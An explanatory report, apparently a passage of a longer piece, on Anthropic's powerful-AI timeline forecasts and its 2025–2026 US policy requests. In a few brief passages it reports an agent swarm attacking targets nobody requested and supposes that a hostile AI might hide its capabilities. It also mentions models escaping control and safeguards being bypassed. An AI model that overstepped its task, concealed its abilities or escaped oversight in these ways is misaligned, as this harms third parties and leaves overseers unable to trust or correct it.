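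Amodei's August 2023 interview with Patel is easily misread as a prediction of human-level AI by 2026. Patel asked when AI would be "kind of human level", and Amodei answered that it depended on the threshold. His estimate of two or three years was only for a model that seems like a generally well-educated person even after an hour of conversation. He said the Claude of that summer felt like an intern in most areas. He warned that a model could pass the conversation test without being able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Those things "may happen at various times after that", he said, though he also suspected that all the thresholds would be reached within a few years.

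In February 2026 Patel told Amodei that the prediction had been right. Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had assumed that a system able to talk like that could also automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had given reasons to doubt this in 2023. He argued that a model has to be strong enough to help the thousand best experts before it can speed up AI research, and that being better than the average person at every task is not enough. He also expected companies to take time to fit chatbots into their work.

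His remark about "a few years" is the closest either 2023 statement comes to giving a date for powerful AI. A few years from August 2023 would be roughly 2026 to 2028, and his forecasts have stayed in that range.

### How sure he was

Between October 2024 and February 2025 the forecast year hardly changed, but Amodei's confidence in it seemed to vary. In October he wrote that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026. A month later he told Fridman that he did not fully believe the straight-line extrapolation, and that there were still scenarios, though fewer and fewer, in which it takes a hundred years. In January he called 2026 or 2027 most likely, and in February he said "possibly". Four months is too short for the evidence to have swung that far in both directions, so most of the variation is probably loose wording.

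In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a firmer and narrower forecast than in any of these statements.

In the second Patel interview, Amodei said he was 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to events nobody can rule out, such as turmoil inside several AI companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories that make advanced chips. He assigned the other half to the possibility that AI masters tasks with checkable answers but never quite manages the rest. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three".

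These odds are lower than the wording of Anthropic's submission implies. If Amodei gave even odds to arrival by early 2028 or early 2029, he must have thought arrival by spring 2027 less likely than not, so he can't have expected it by then in the ordinary sense of the word. A year earlier, he may well have expected it.

The odds also fit badly with the Paris statement. A forecaster who is 90% sure of something by 2036 should be less than 90% sure of it by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly". Taken literally, the two statements imply that his confidence fell sharply in a year. But in the conversation where he gave the odds, he said he had "very high conviction" that AI would get there within a few years, and later in it he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%". He was evidently giving a rough sense of his confidence each time, so small differences between his percentages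 mean little.

There does seem to have been a larger change in Amodei's confidence. He told Patel that when he first saw language models scale, in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance of being right. By 2026 he was at 90% for the decade ahead. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that he had become more confident over time, though still not certain, that AI would surpass people in every area.

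Amodei told Patel that in *Machines of Loving Grace* he had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". The essay was much more tentative. He immediately added that the date was a hunch, which is closer to what he wrote.

The word "likely" in June 2026 applies only if the scaling laws continue to hold, so it may not be an increase on February's 50/50. For illustration, if the laws have a 75% chance of holding and powerful AI then has a 70% chance of arriving on time, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.70, or about 53%.

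### What could delay it

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that the main thing that could stop AI from passing his conversation test was a deliberate slowdown by a company, the industry or a government for safety reasons. He did not see money or logistics as a serious obstacle.

By 2026 Amodei was writing mainly about whether the trend would last. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that if the exponential trend continued, "which is not certain", it could not be more than a few years before AI was better than people at essentially everything. The forecast in June again depended on the scaling laws holding.

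Then in September, Amodei asked for the slowdown himself, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But he was more open to a slowdown in his 2023 Senate testimony, when he said that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

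If the industry follows his advice to slow down and powerful AI arrives in 2029, part of the delay will have been deliberate. That advice would excuse the missed forecast only if companies actually slowed down. The step Anthropic committed to immediately was giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, which lets them check whether a company is keeping its promises but doesn't by itself slow development.

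### One essay, several forecasts

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, and journalists took quite different forecasts from it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses within a year or two. He had written that this had a decent chance of happening in that time but was not definite. Fortune came closer, reporting that powerful AI "may materialize" as soon as the next one to two years. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a passage about chip sales to China, in which he called it "very likely" that the critical period for building the country of geniuses would fall within the next several years. The essay gives moderate odds for the early date, which Axios presented as firm, and high odds for the later one.

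Other accounts changed the capability Amodei forecast. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* used "AGI", a term Amodei avoids, in its headline, but kept his warning that the wait could be much longer. A page of predictions on Lockwood's personal website lists Amodei as expecting "superintelligence" as early as 2026. That word usually means AI far beyond any human at everything, which is more than Amodei's definition requires. The page compares his date with a forecast of AGI between 2030 and 2035 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Some of the gap between the two forecasts may be real, but readers can't tell how much because the page uses a different term for each.

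It is also easy to confuse a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive with a forecast of its effects. Amodei wrote in a footnote that AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years, and that it would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Counted from January 2026, the second range runs to January 2031. Citing the jobs forecast as his date for powerful AI makes his prediction seem years later than it is.

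### Since September 2026

In February, Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In the title of a clip from its interview with him that month, CBS News (2026) said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress.

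Amodei doesn't seem to have said by autumn that his June estimate of a "year or two" had become shorter, although faster progress ought to bring the date forward. The nearest he came was a warning about a July incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period, March to September 2027, overlaps the beginning of his June window for powerful AI. But a system could break into computers on a huge scale without being able to write good novels or match the best biologists.

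His forecast for medicine is a weaker hint. His estimate of 5 to 10 years to cure most diseases originally started from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September he wrote of "the next 5–10 years". Taken literally, that would mean powerful AI was arriving as he wrote. More likely, he was summarising his earlier essay for a general audience and wasn't being precise about the starting point.

In November Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". His definition of powerful AI requires this in most relevant fields, along with skilled computer use and weeks of independent work, so he was describing a process that is still going on. He also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he treated as not having happened yet.

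By early December 2026, Amodei does not appear to have said either that powerful AI has arrived or that it is late. In February he thought no announcement would be needed. He told Patel that "we would know it", as would everyone in Washington, and that it was very clear "we don't have that now". The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees but describes two exceptions. A very capable AI that was hostile to its makers might hide its abilities, or a company might build powerful AI, keep it for its own use and tell nobody. The second matters more for the forecast because the definition doesn't require a public release, so powerful AI could arrive on schedule inside a company while everyone outside thought it was late.

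## Do others at Anthropic share the forecast?

Most of the Anthropic staff who have spoken publicly expect AI to match human experts within a few years, but few have named a date as early as Amodei's. Co-founder Jack Clark gave the clearest support in 2025, when he backed a date of late 2026 or early 2027. By May 2026, he was giving odds that implied this timeline was unlikely.

### Jack Clark's dates

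In March 2025 Clark told *Politico* that "we have this notion" of powerful AI arriving in late 2026 or early 2027. He also promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" that year about how fast AI was moving, so he was speaking for the company as well as himself. In September 2025 he confirmed that Anthropic still held roughly this forecast.

He did not expect a sudden economic transformation to follow. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen that spring (*Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, Conversations with Tyler, Ep. 242), he predicted growth of 3–5% rather than the 20–30% that some optimists expect, because the physical world is hard to change quickly.

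In May 2026, Clark estimated the chance of a related event, a frontier model training its own successor with no human help. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put it at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027, and did not expect it in 2026. He told Axios that people would be able to tell such a system "Make a better version of yourself" and leave it to do the rest.

Clark's argument is that AI research is mostly methodical engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again, and AI can already do much of this. He gave two tests as examples:

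- One test asks AI agents to improve small language models by further training. The best agents scored 25–28%, against 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.
- Anthropic asks its own models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

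Clark kept the 2027 figure lower because he thought AI research also needs some original ideas, and AI had not yet produced any that transformed the field. In one project, mathematicians used a Gemini model to work on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and found one of them mildly interesting. Clark wrote that if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

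Clark's 30% was for a model that trains its successor by the end of 2027, not for powerful AI. But an AI that met Amodei's definition of powerful AI should be able to build a successor. If so, Clark couldn't consistently give powerful AI more than a 30% chance by that date. If he spread the 30% evenly over 2027, the most he could give it by the end of April would be about 10%.

The same method gives at most 45% by mid-2028. In June 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI was likely by then if the scaling laws held. Clark was therefore somewhat more cautious than Amodei, but the gap is small given how loosely both men speak and that Amodei's estimate was conditional.

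In June, Favaro and Clark (2026) wrote in *When AI builds itself*, an essay for the Anthropic Institute, that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. They projected that in 2027 AI might handle tasks that take a person weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in early 2026, and they estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. A year of growth at that rate gives 96 hours, or 12 working days. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it gives about 39 hours, or roughly one working week. Either result would bring AI near the independence that Amodei's definition requires, but models succeed only about half the time on tasks of these lengths, which would be too unreliable for an employee.

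Clark used his strongest language on 17 October 2026, in a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, published as *Import AI 477*. "The singularity is here," he said (Clark, 2026). He meant that AI was in the early stages of speeding up science and technology so much that people would struggle to keep up, not that powerful AI had already arrived. In 2024 Amodei had rejected only a near-instant singularity, and Clark was talking about the coming years, so they disagree less than their words suggest.

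Clark's evidence included AI-generated solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. He said that AI had supplied the core insights for many of them. In May he had said 2027 was unlikely because AI lacked original insight, so by his own reasoning his odds for 2027 should have risen.

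### Other co-founders and researchers

Ben Mann, another co-founder, put the "50th percentile chance" of "some kind of super intelligence" at about 2028 on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast in July 2025 (transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025). That means he thought it as likely as not to exist by then. If he meant superintelligence in its usual sense, he would expect powerful AI by 2028 or earlier. But "some kind of" is vague, and he may have meant much the same thing as Amodei.

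Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, told the Guardian in December 2025 that he expected people to face a decision between 2027 and 2030 about whether to let AI systems train their successors. They won't have to make that decision until the systems are nearly capable of it, so this is also a rough forecast of the event Clark wrote about. Clark's date of late 2028 is close to the middle of Kaplan's range. Kaplan also said that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, or between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

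Among the researchers, Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo Zero at DeepMind before joining Anthropic, came closest to Amodei's date. In an October 2025 interview, *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, he extrapolated from the length of task that models can complete, which he thought was doubling every three to four months. He expected agents to work alone for a full day in 2026 and to reach expert level across a wide range of work by 2027. Amodei's definition of powerful AI sets a higher standard, that of a Nobel winner, so Schrittwieser could be right about 2027 without powerful AI arriving that year.

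Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made a narrower prediction on the Dwarkesh Podcast in mid-2025, saying they expected agents to use computers reliably by the end of 2026. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the example of an agent that does someone's tax return by finding receipts in email and shopping accounts, chasing missing invoices, asking about doubtful expenses and filing the form. He gave even odds that an agent could do this for his small business by 2028. Skilled computer use is part of the definition of powerful AI, so Douglas and Bricken expected that part on roughly Amodei's schedule.

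The two researchers also predicted that AI would take over much office work, but this is a poor guide to when they expected powerful AI, because they thought it could happen without any better kind of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Douglas forecast a "drop in white-collar workers" within two to five years even if AI progress stalled. Bricken reasoned that companies could collect enough training data on each office task to automate it with existing methods.

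Avital Balwit, the company's chief of staff, suggested a short timeline before Amodei published his essay. "The next three years might be the last few years that I work," she wrote in an essay that Fortune (2024) quoted in June 2024. Three years from then is mid-2027. She was writing about her own job and, like Amodei in 2024, presented her timeline only as a possibility.

### Was Greenblatt right?

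In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who had commented on Patel's essay, wrote that he knew of nobody at Anthropic except Clark and Amodei with timelines as short as early 2027. He added that many people there seemed to have timelines "only somewhat longer". The remark is in a footnote to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

The public statements mostly support him. Mann and Kaplan both gave somewhat later dates, and Schrittwieser, who came closest to being an exception, was forecasting something less capable. Since then, Clark and Amodei have themselves moved towards later dates. Amodei's odds in February 2026 made early 2027 less likely than not, and Clark's figures in May pointed to the second half of 2028.

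These few statements can't establish what the rest of the staff believe. Podcast hosts and reporters are more likely to quote an employee with a striking forecast than one who expects AI to take decades. The speakers also influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Clark, for example, thanked Balwit, Marina Favaro and another colleague, Holden Karnofsky, for comments on his May essay.

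They also have a stake in the subject. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted Clark's *Politico* interview on his blog, wrote that he usually ignores such predictions from AI companies, which are raising money and trying to influence policy. He made a partial exception for Clark because of the quality of his newsletter. Those incentives could push forecasts earlier, but they don't explain why Clark and Amodei moved theirs later while Anthropic was still raising money and lobbying.

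### Disagreement about risk

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He warned that some developers believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That time frame fits the dates his colleagues had given. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

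Hubinger, who stayed, and Coxon, who left, disagreed about whether a company that expects dangerous AI so soon should be building it, not about when it would arrive. Other researchers resigning from AI companies had given similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, important staff who were staying publicly agreed.

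### Whose forecast is it?

Anthropic adopted the date as a company, but worded the forecast more firmly in some places than in others. The phrase "we expect" comes from the blog post announcing its March 2025 recommendations to the White House. In the recommendations themselves, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt noticed the difference, and also pointed to a sentence in the recommendations that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The recommendations therefore present powerful AI as possible by late 2026 or 2027 and nearly certain by January 2029.

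The date came from Amodei's essay, but Greenblatt called the forecast official because Anthropic had published it in its own name and Amodei leads and represents the company. He added that most employees might not agree. His description is fair for March 2025, and Clark's use of "we" that month supports it.

In 2026 the company's publications became less definite about dates but more specific about the process. In May the Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads, published a research agenda that raised the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI suddenly starts improving very quickly. The agenda proposed studying how company leaders and governments could rehearse for one, as in a fire drill. The June essay projected that AI would handle longer tasks in 2027, without promising a "country of geniuses".

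"Anthropic's forecast" is best understood as Amodei's forecast, which the company endorsed in 2025 and Clark defended. His colleagues more loosely expect AI to do most expert work, or train its own successors, sometime between 2027 and 2030. If powerful AI has not appeared by the middle of 2027, the company will have missed the date in its blog post, but Mann's, Kaplan's and Clark's forecasts could still come true.

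## What did Anthropic ask of the US government, and how was it received?

Anthropic presented its forecast to the US government on 6 March 2025 in a ten-page letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office, which advises the president, was collecting comments for an "AI Action Plan". Anthropic (2025) argued that the government had little time to prepare for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and listed what it should do. The company kept making requests based on the same forecast for the next 21 months. It mostly wanted help to build AI faster and more securely in 2025, but by late 2026 it wanted help to slow down.

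### Four versions of one date

Amodei's essay, the letter and the web page announcing the letter all give different versions of the forecast, and the letter gives two.

| Where | Wording | What it commits Anthropic to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No date. 2026 is the earliest year he thought plausible |
| Letter to OSTP, March 2025 | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | No date. This also gives only the earliest plausible time |
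| The same letter | Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | Arrival before 20 January 2029 |
| Web page, March 2025 | "we expect" powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Arrival probably by about spring 2027 |

A forecaster could write "as soon as late 2026" while thinking 2030 more likely, but "we expect" is a prediction. Anthropic's web page attributed this prediction to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is more tentative, and used it to announce a letter that doesn't contain it. The most likely explanation is a careless summary. But a web page is easier to quote than a ten-page letter, and critics have generally held the company to the firmer wording.

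The line about "this Administration" is also a firm commitment, and Anthropic repeated it in the letter's conclusion, prefaced by "We believe". Its deadline is nearly two years later than the web page's. Anthropic was also telling the president's staff that the technology would arrive while they were in office, which may be why the company put the line on the first page. By July 2025, in a public reply to the finished Action Plan, Anthropic said only that powerful AI would arrive "in the coming years".

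### What the letter asked for

In the letter, Anthropic first asked the government to learn how to test AI models, foreign or domestic, for dangers to national security. The company expected dramatic advances within two to four years, especially in skills relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already showed "concerning improvements" in the biological skills. Anthropic had also tested DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the person asking was plainly malicious.

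In 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, and to give officials classified computers on which to run evaluations. It did not ask for compulsory tests, because it wrote that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather such evidence.

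Anthropic's most detailed requests concerned exports of AI chips. It wanted the government to ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for that market to stay within the existing export limits. The H20 was weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which mattered because in reinforcement learning a model practises by writing out huge numbers of attempts. Anthropic also wanted to make smuggling harder. Under a January 2025 rule, buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a review, and these orders didn't count towards any national cap. Anthropic asked the government to lower that number. For countries at high risk of smuggling, it wanted a formal agreement with the US before they could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

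Someone who stole a finished model would bypass all of these controls, because they would not need the restricted chips to train it. So Anthropic also asked for classified communication channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new security standards for data centres.

Anthropic also proposed a national target of 50 more gigawatts of electric power for AI by 2027. It projected that training one leading model would by then take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. To meet the target, it asked for faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines and the use of federal land.

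The last two requests concerned the government's own work and the economy. Anthropic proposed that agencies find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to each one. As an AI company, it stood to gain directly from this. It also wanted official surveys to include questions about how people and businesses use AI, and a study of how AI might change what the government can tax.

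Better tests, tighter security and better statistics would be worth having even if powerful AI took until 2035, so for these requests the forecast was mainly a reason to act quickly. The energy target depends more on the date, because trying to add 50 gigawatts in under three years makes sense only if the power is expected to be needed soon.

### What the administration accepted

The White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, and Anthropic was pleased with much of it. The plan included faster permits for data centres and power, wider federal use of AI, and continued work by the testing body, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its letter, though it did not mention the 50-gigawatt target.

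This is poor evidence that officials believed the forecast, because the administration already wanted more energy and fewer permits before Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's letter even praised the administration's "Day 1" work on energy. The request for chip export controls depended more heavily on the next few years being decisive, and officials moved against it. They restricted H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July.

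Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep China dependent on American technology. Anthropic replied that the Chinese government would pursue self-reliance regardless, and that the sales would relieve a serious shortage of chips. It conceded that the Chinese company Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But Huawei struggled to make enough of them, and no Chinese chip could move data in and out of memory as fast as the H20, which limits how quickly a model can generate text. A few years of chip sales matter much more to someone who expects powerful AI in two years than to someone who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology for decades. Anthropic has been more consistent about export controls than about any of its other requests. In June 2026 Amodei compared a country with powerful AI to Second World War Marines, and one three years behind to medieval swordsmen.

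Anthropic was also disappointed that the plan did not require AI companies to publish their safety tests. It opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which it called "too blunt an instrument" if the federal government passed no AI laws of its own.

### Transparency laws and the charge of regulatory capture

With no federal law expected soon, Anthropic backed state laws, helping to pass SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. The company asked only for transparency, meaning that developers must disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei later explained that although everyone could see AI might become dangerous, nobody knew which rules would help. He said Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can easily put 95% of the effort into things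 that hardly matter. Such a list is usually harder to revise quickly in a law than in a company policy.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to write rules that serve it, for example by imposing costs that small rivals can't afford. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it.

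Clark said he found the attack perplexing, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He argued that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 did not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department as a sign of good relations.

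The revenue threshold is a strong but incomplete answer. The legal website Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from extra work. For instance, a small company that sells to a large one may have to meet the same standards in its contracts.

Critics who want stricter laws have accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, complained that the company opposed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and points to two public letters. In the second, written after legislators had amended the bill, he judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If Anthropic had wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork, SB 1047 would have served it better, so its record on California law doesn't fit Sacks's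 theory well, though it does fit a preference for rules the company can easily follow.

Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI. He didn't dispute the date, but an early date strengthens the case for passing a law now. Quartz was similarly suspicious of Amodei's January 2026 essay, reading it partly as a "positioning statement" by the head of a company with a great deal of money at stake.

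### The Pentagon

The good relations with the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, lasted only a few more months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

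Anthropic urged the Pentagon to use its full authority to buy AI faster. A year and a half later, it was suing the government over the designation. In August a federal district court largely agreed with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, however, a panel of appeals court judges let the designation stand, though not unanimously. Anthropic wants all the judges of that court to hear the dispute again.

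This dispute was about what customers may do with existing models, and both sides could have taken the same positions even if they had expected powerful AI in 2050. But Amodei has connected these uses to powerful AI in his writing. In June 2026 he argued that it could be the ultimate tool of autocracy in the wrong hands. He asked for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to the government's bulk purchases of Americans' personal data from companies.

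### Binding tests, and a shutdown

In the same June essay, Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough. He believed that Claude Mythos Preview, with its skill at finding weaknesses in software, had shown that the risks were real. He proposed treating the most capable models like new aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify as safe before an airline can fly them. Amodei wanted the law to work like this:

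- A qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute.
- It would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI research by AI that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

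The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government inspects. He thought the rules might have to be much stricter if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to write those stricter rules yet. His other requests included payments to workers who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI, and faster approval of unusually effective drugs.

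His argument for the tests relied less on the forecast than the 2025 letter had, and mainly on what models could already do. He used the forecast to explain the urgency, because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". He thought the policies under discussion were at least a year behind the technology.

Axios published *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) on 10 June. Within three days, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released that Tuesday. After the release, officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest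 AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company complied by withdrawing both models, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's conduct, saying the way it handled the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

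The episode is relevant to what Anthropic was asking for, although nobody involved was arguing about when powerful AI would arrive. Officials used a law designed for exports to do roughly what Amodei wanted a safety regulator to do. They did it in days, without the outside assessment or the safeguards against arbitrary decisions that he had proposed.

### The leaked bill

Anthropic had published a legislative proposal alongside the June essay and was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main points. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,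 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

These conditions are much narrower than the "unacceptable risks" of the June essay. They also omit the fourth risk on Amodei's list, AI speeding up dangerous AI research, as a ground for blocking a model. That risk is the one most closely tied to his forecast, and in September he had named it as the main reason AI was advancing so much faster. Officials might also struggle to meet the "imminent" test if a model's main danger is that it will help to build a far more dangerous one six months later.

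Anthropic's bill angered people who normally side with the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quoted advocates who were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He argued that the bill might make it legally harder to block a model than it is today. Events in June support this argument, since Commerce stopped two models within days, and under Anthropic's bill it would first have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

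An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as the "sensible policies" the company had promoted since June, but within days the company promised to rewrite part of the bill. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

Ten days after the leak, Anthropic filed to go public. It told investors in the filing that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It also warned that the fight with the Pentagon could seriously damage its reputation however the courts ruled. This is weak evidence against the idea that its warnings about AI are pure self-interest. A company has legal reasons not to mislead investors about what could hurt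 it, but companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, and Anthropic spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on them.

### Asking for a slowdown

Amodei's requests to slow AI down depend on the forecast more than his other requests do. If powerful AI were 20 years away, safety researchers would have time to catch up without anyone slowing down.

Anthropic had raised the idea in June, when it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. Scientific American reported that Anthropic gave few specifics, beyond citing treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model and saying that the leading companies would have to prove they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next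 Generation of AI*, an analyst for the Council on Foreign Relations agreed with the warning but thought the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

According to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, more than 1,300 employees from every leading American AI company signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

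The plan Amodei set out in September 2026 began with outside evaluators, whom Anthropic had agreed to admit at once. These "embedded evaluators", from groups such as the testing organisation METR, would work inside an AI company with nearly the access of an employee, much as some bank regulators work inside banks. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Such agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, so the government would have to permit them. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, while keeping chips from China.

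Anthropic's rivals responded more warmly than they had before. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly promised embedded evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The White House later backed similar steps in its Accord on Super Intelligence and set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both, though the administration was still fighting Anthropic in court.

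On 30 November he went further and proposed five elements for a federal law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and it would give regulators a speed limit on AI that improves AI and a way to control the overall pace. He also differed from the leaked bill on state laws, writing that federal rules should mostly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with the law should not protect an AI company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agreed strongly on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

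### Fourteen days

Under the speed limit, a company that finished a model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend the wait. This is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

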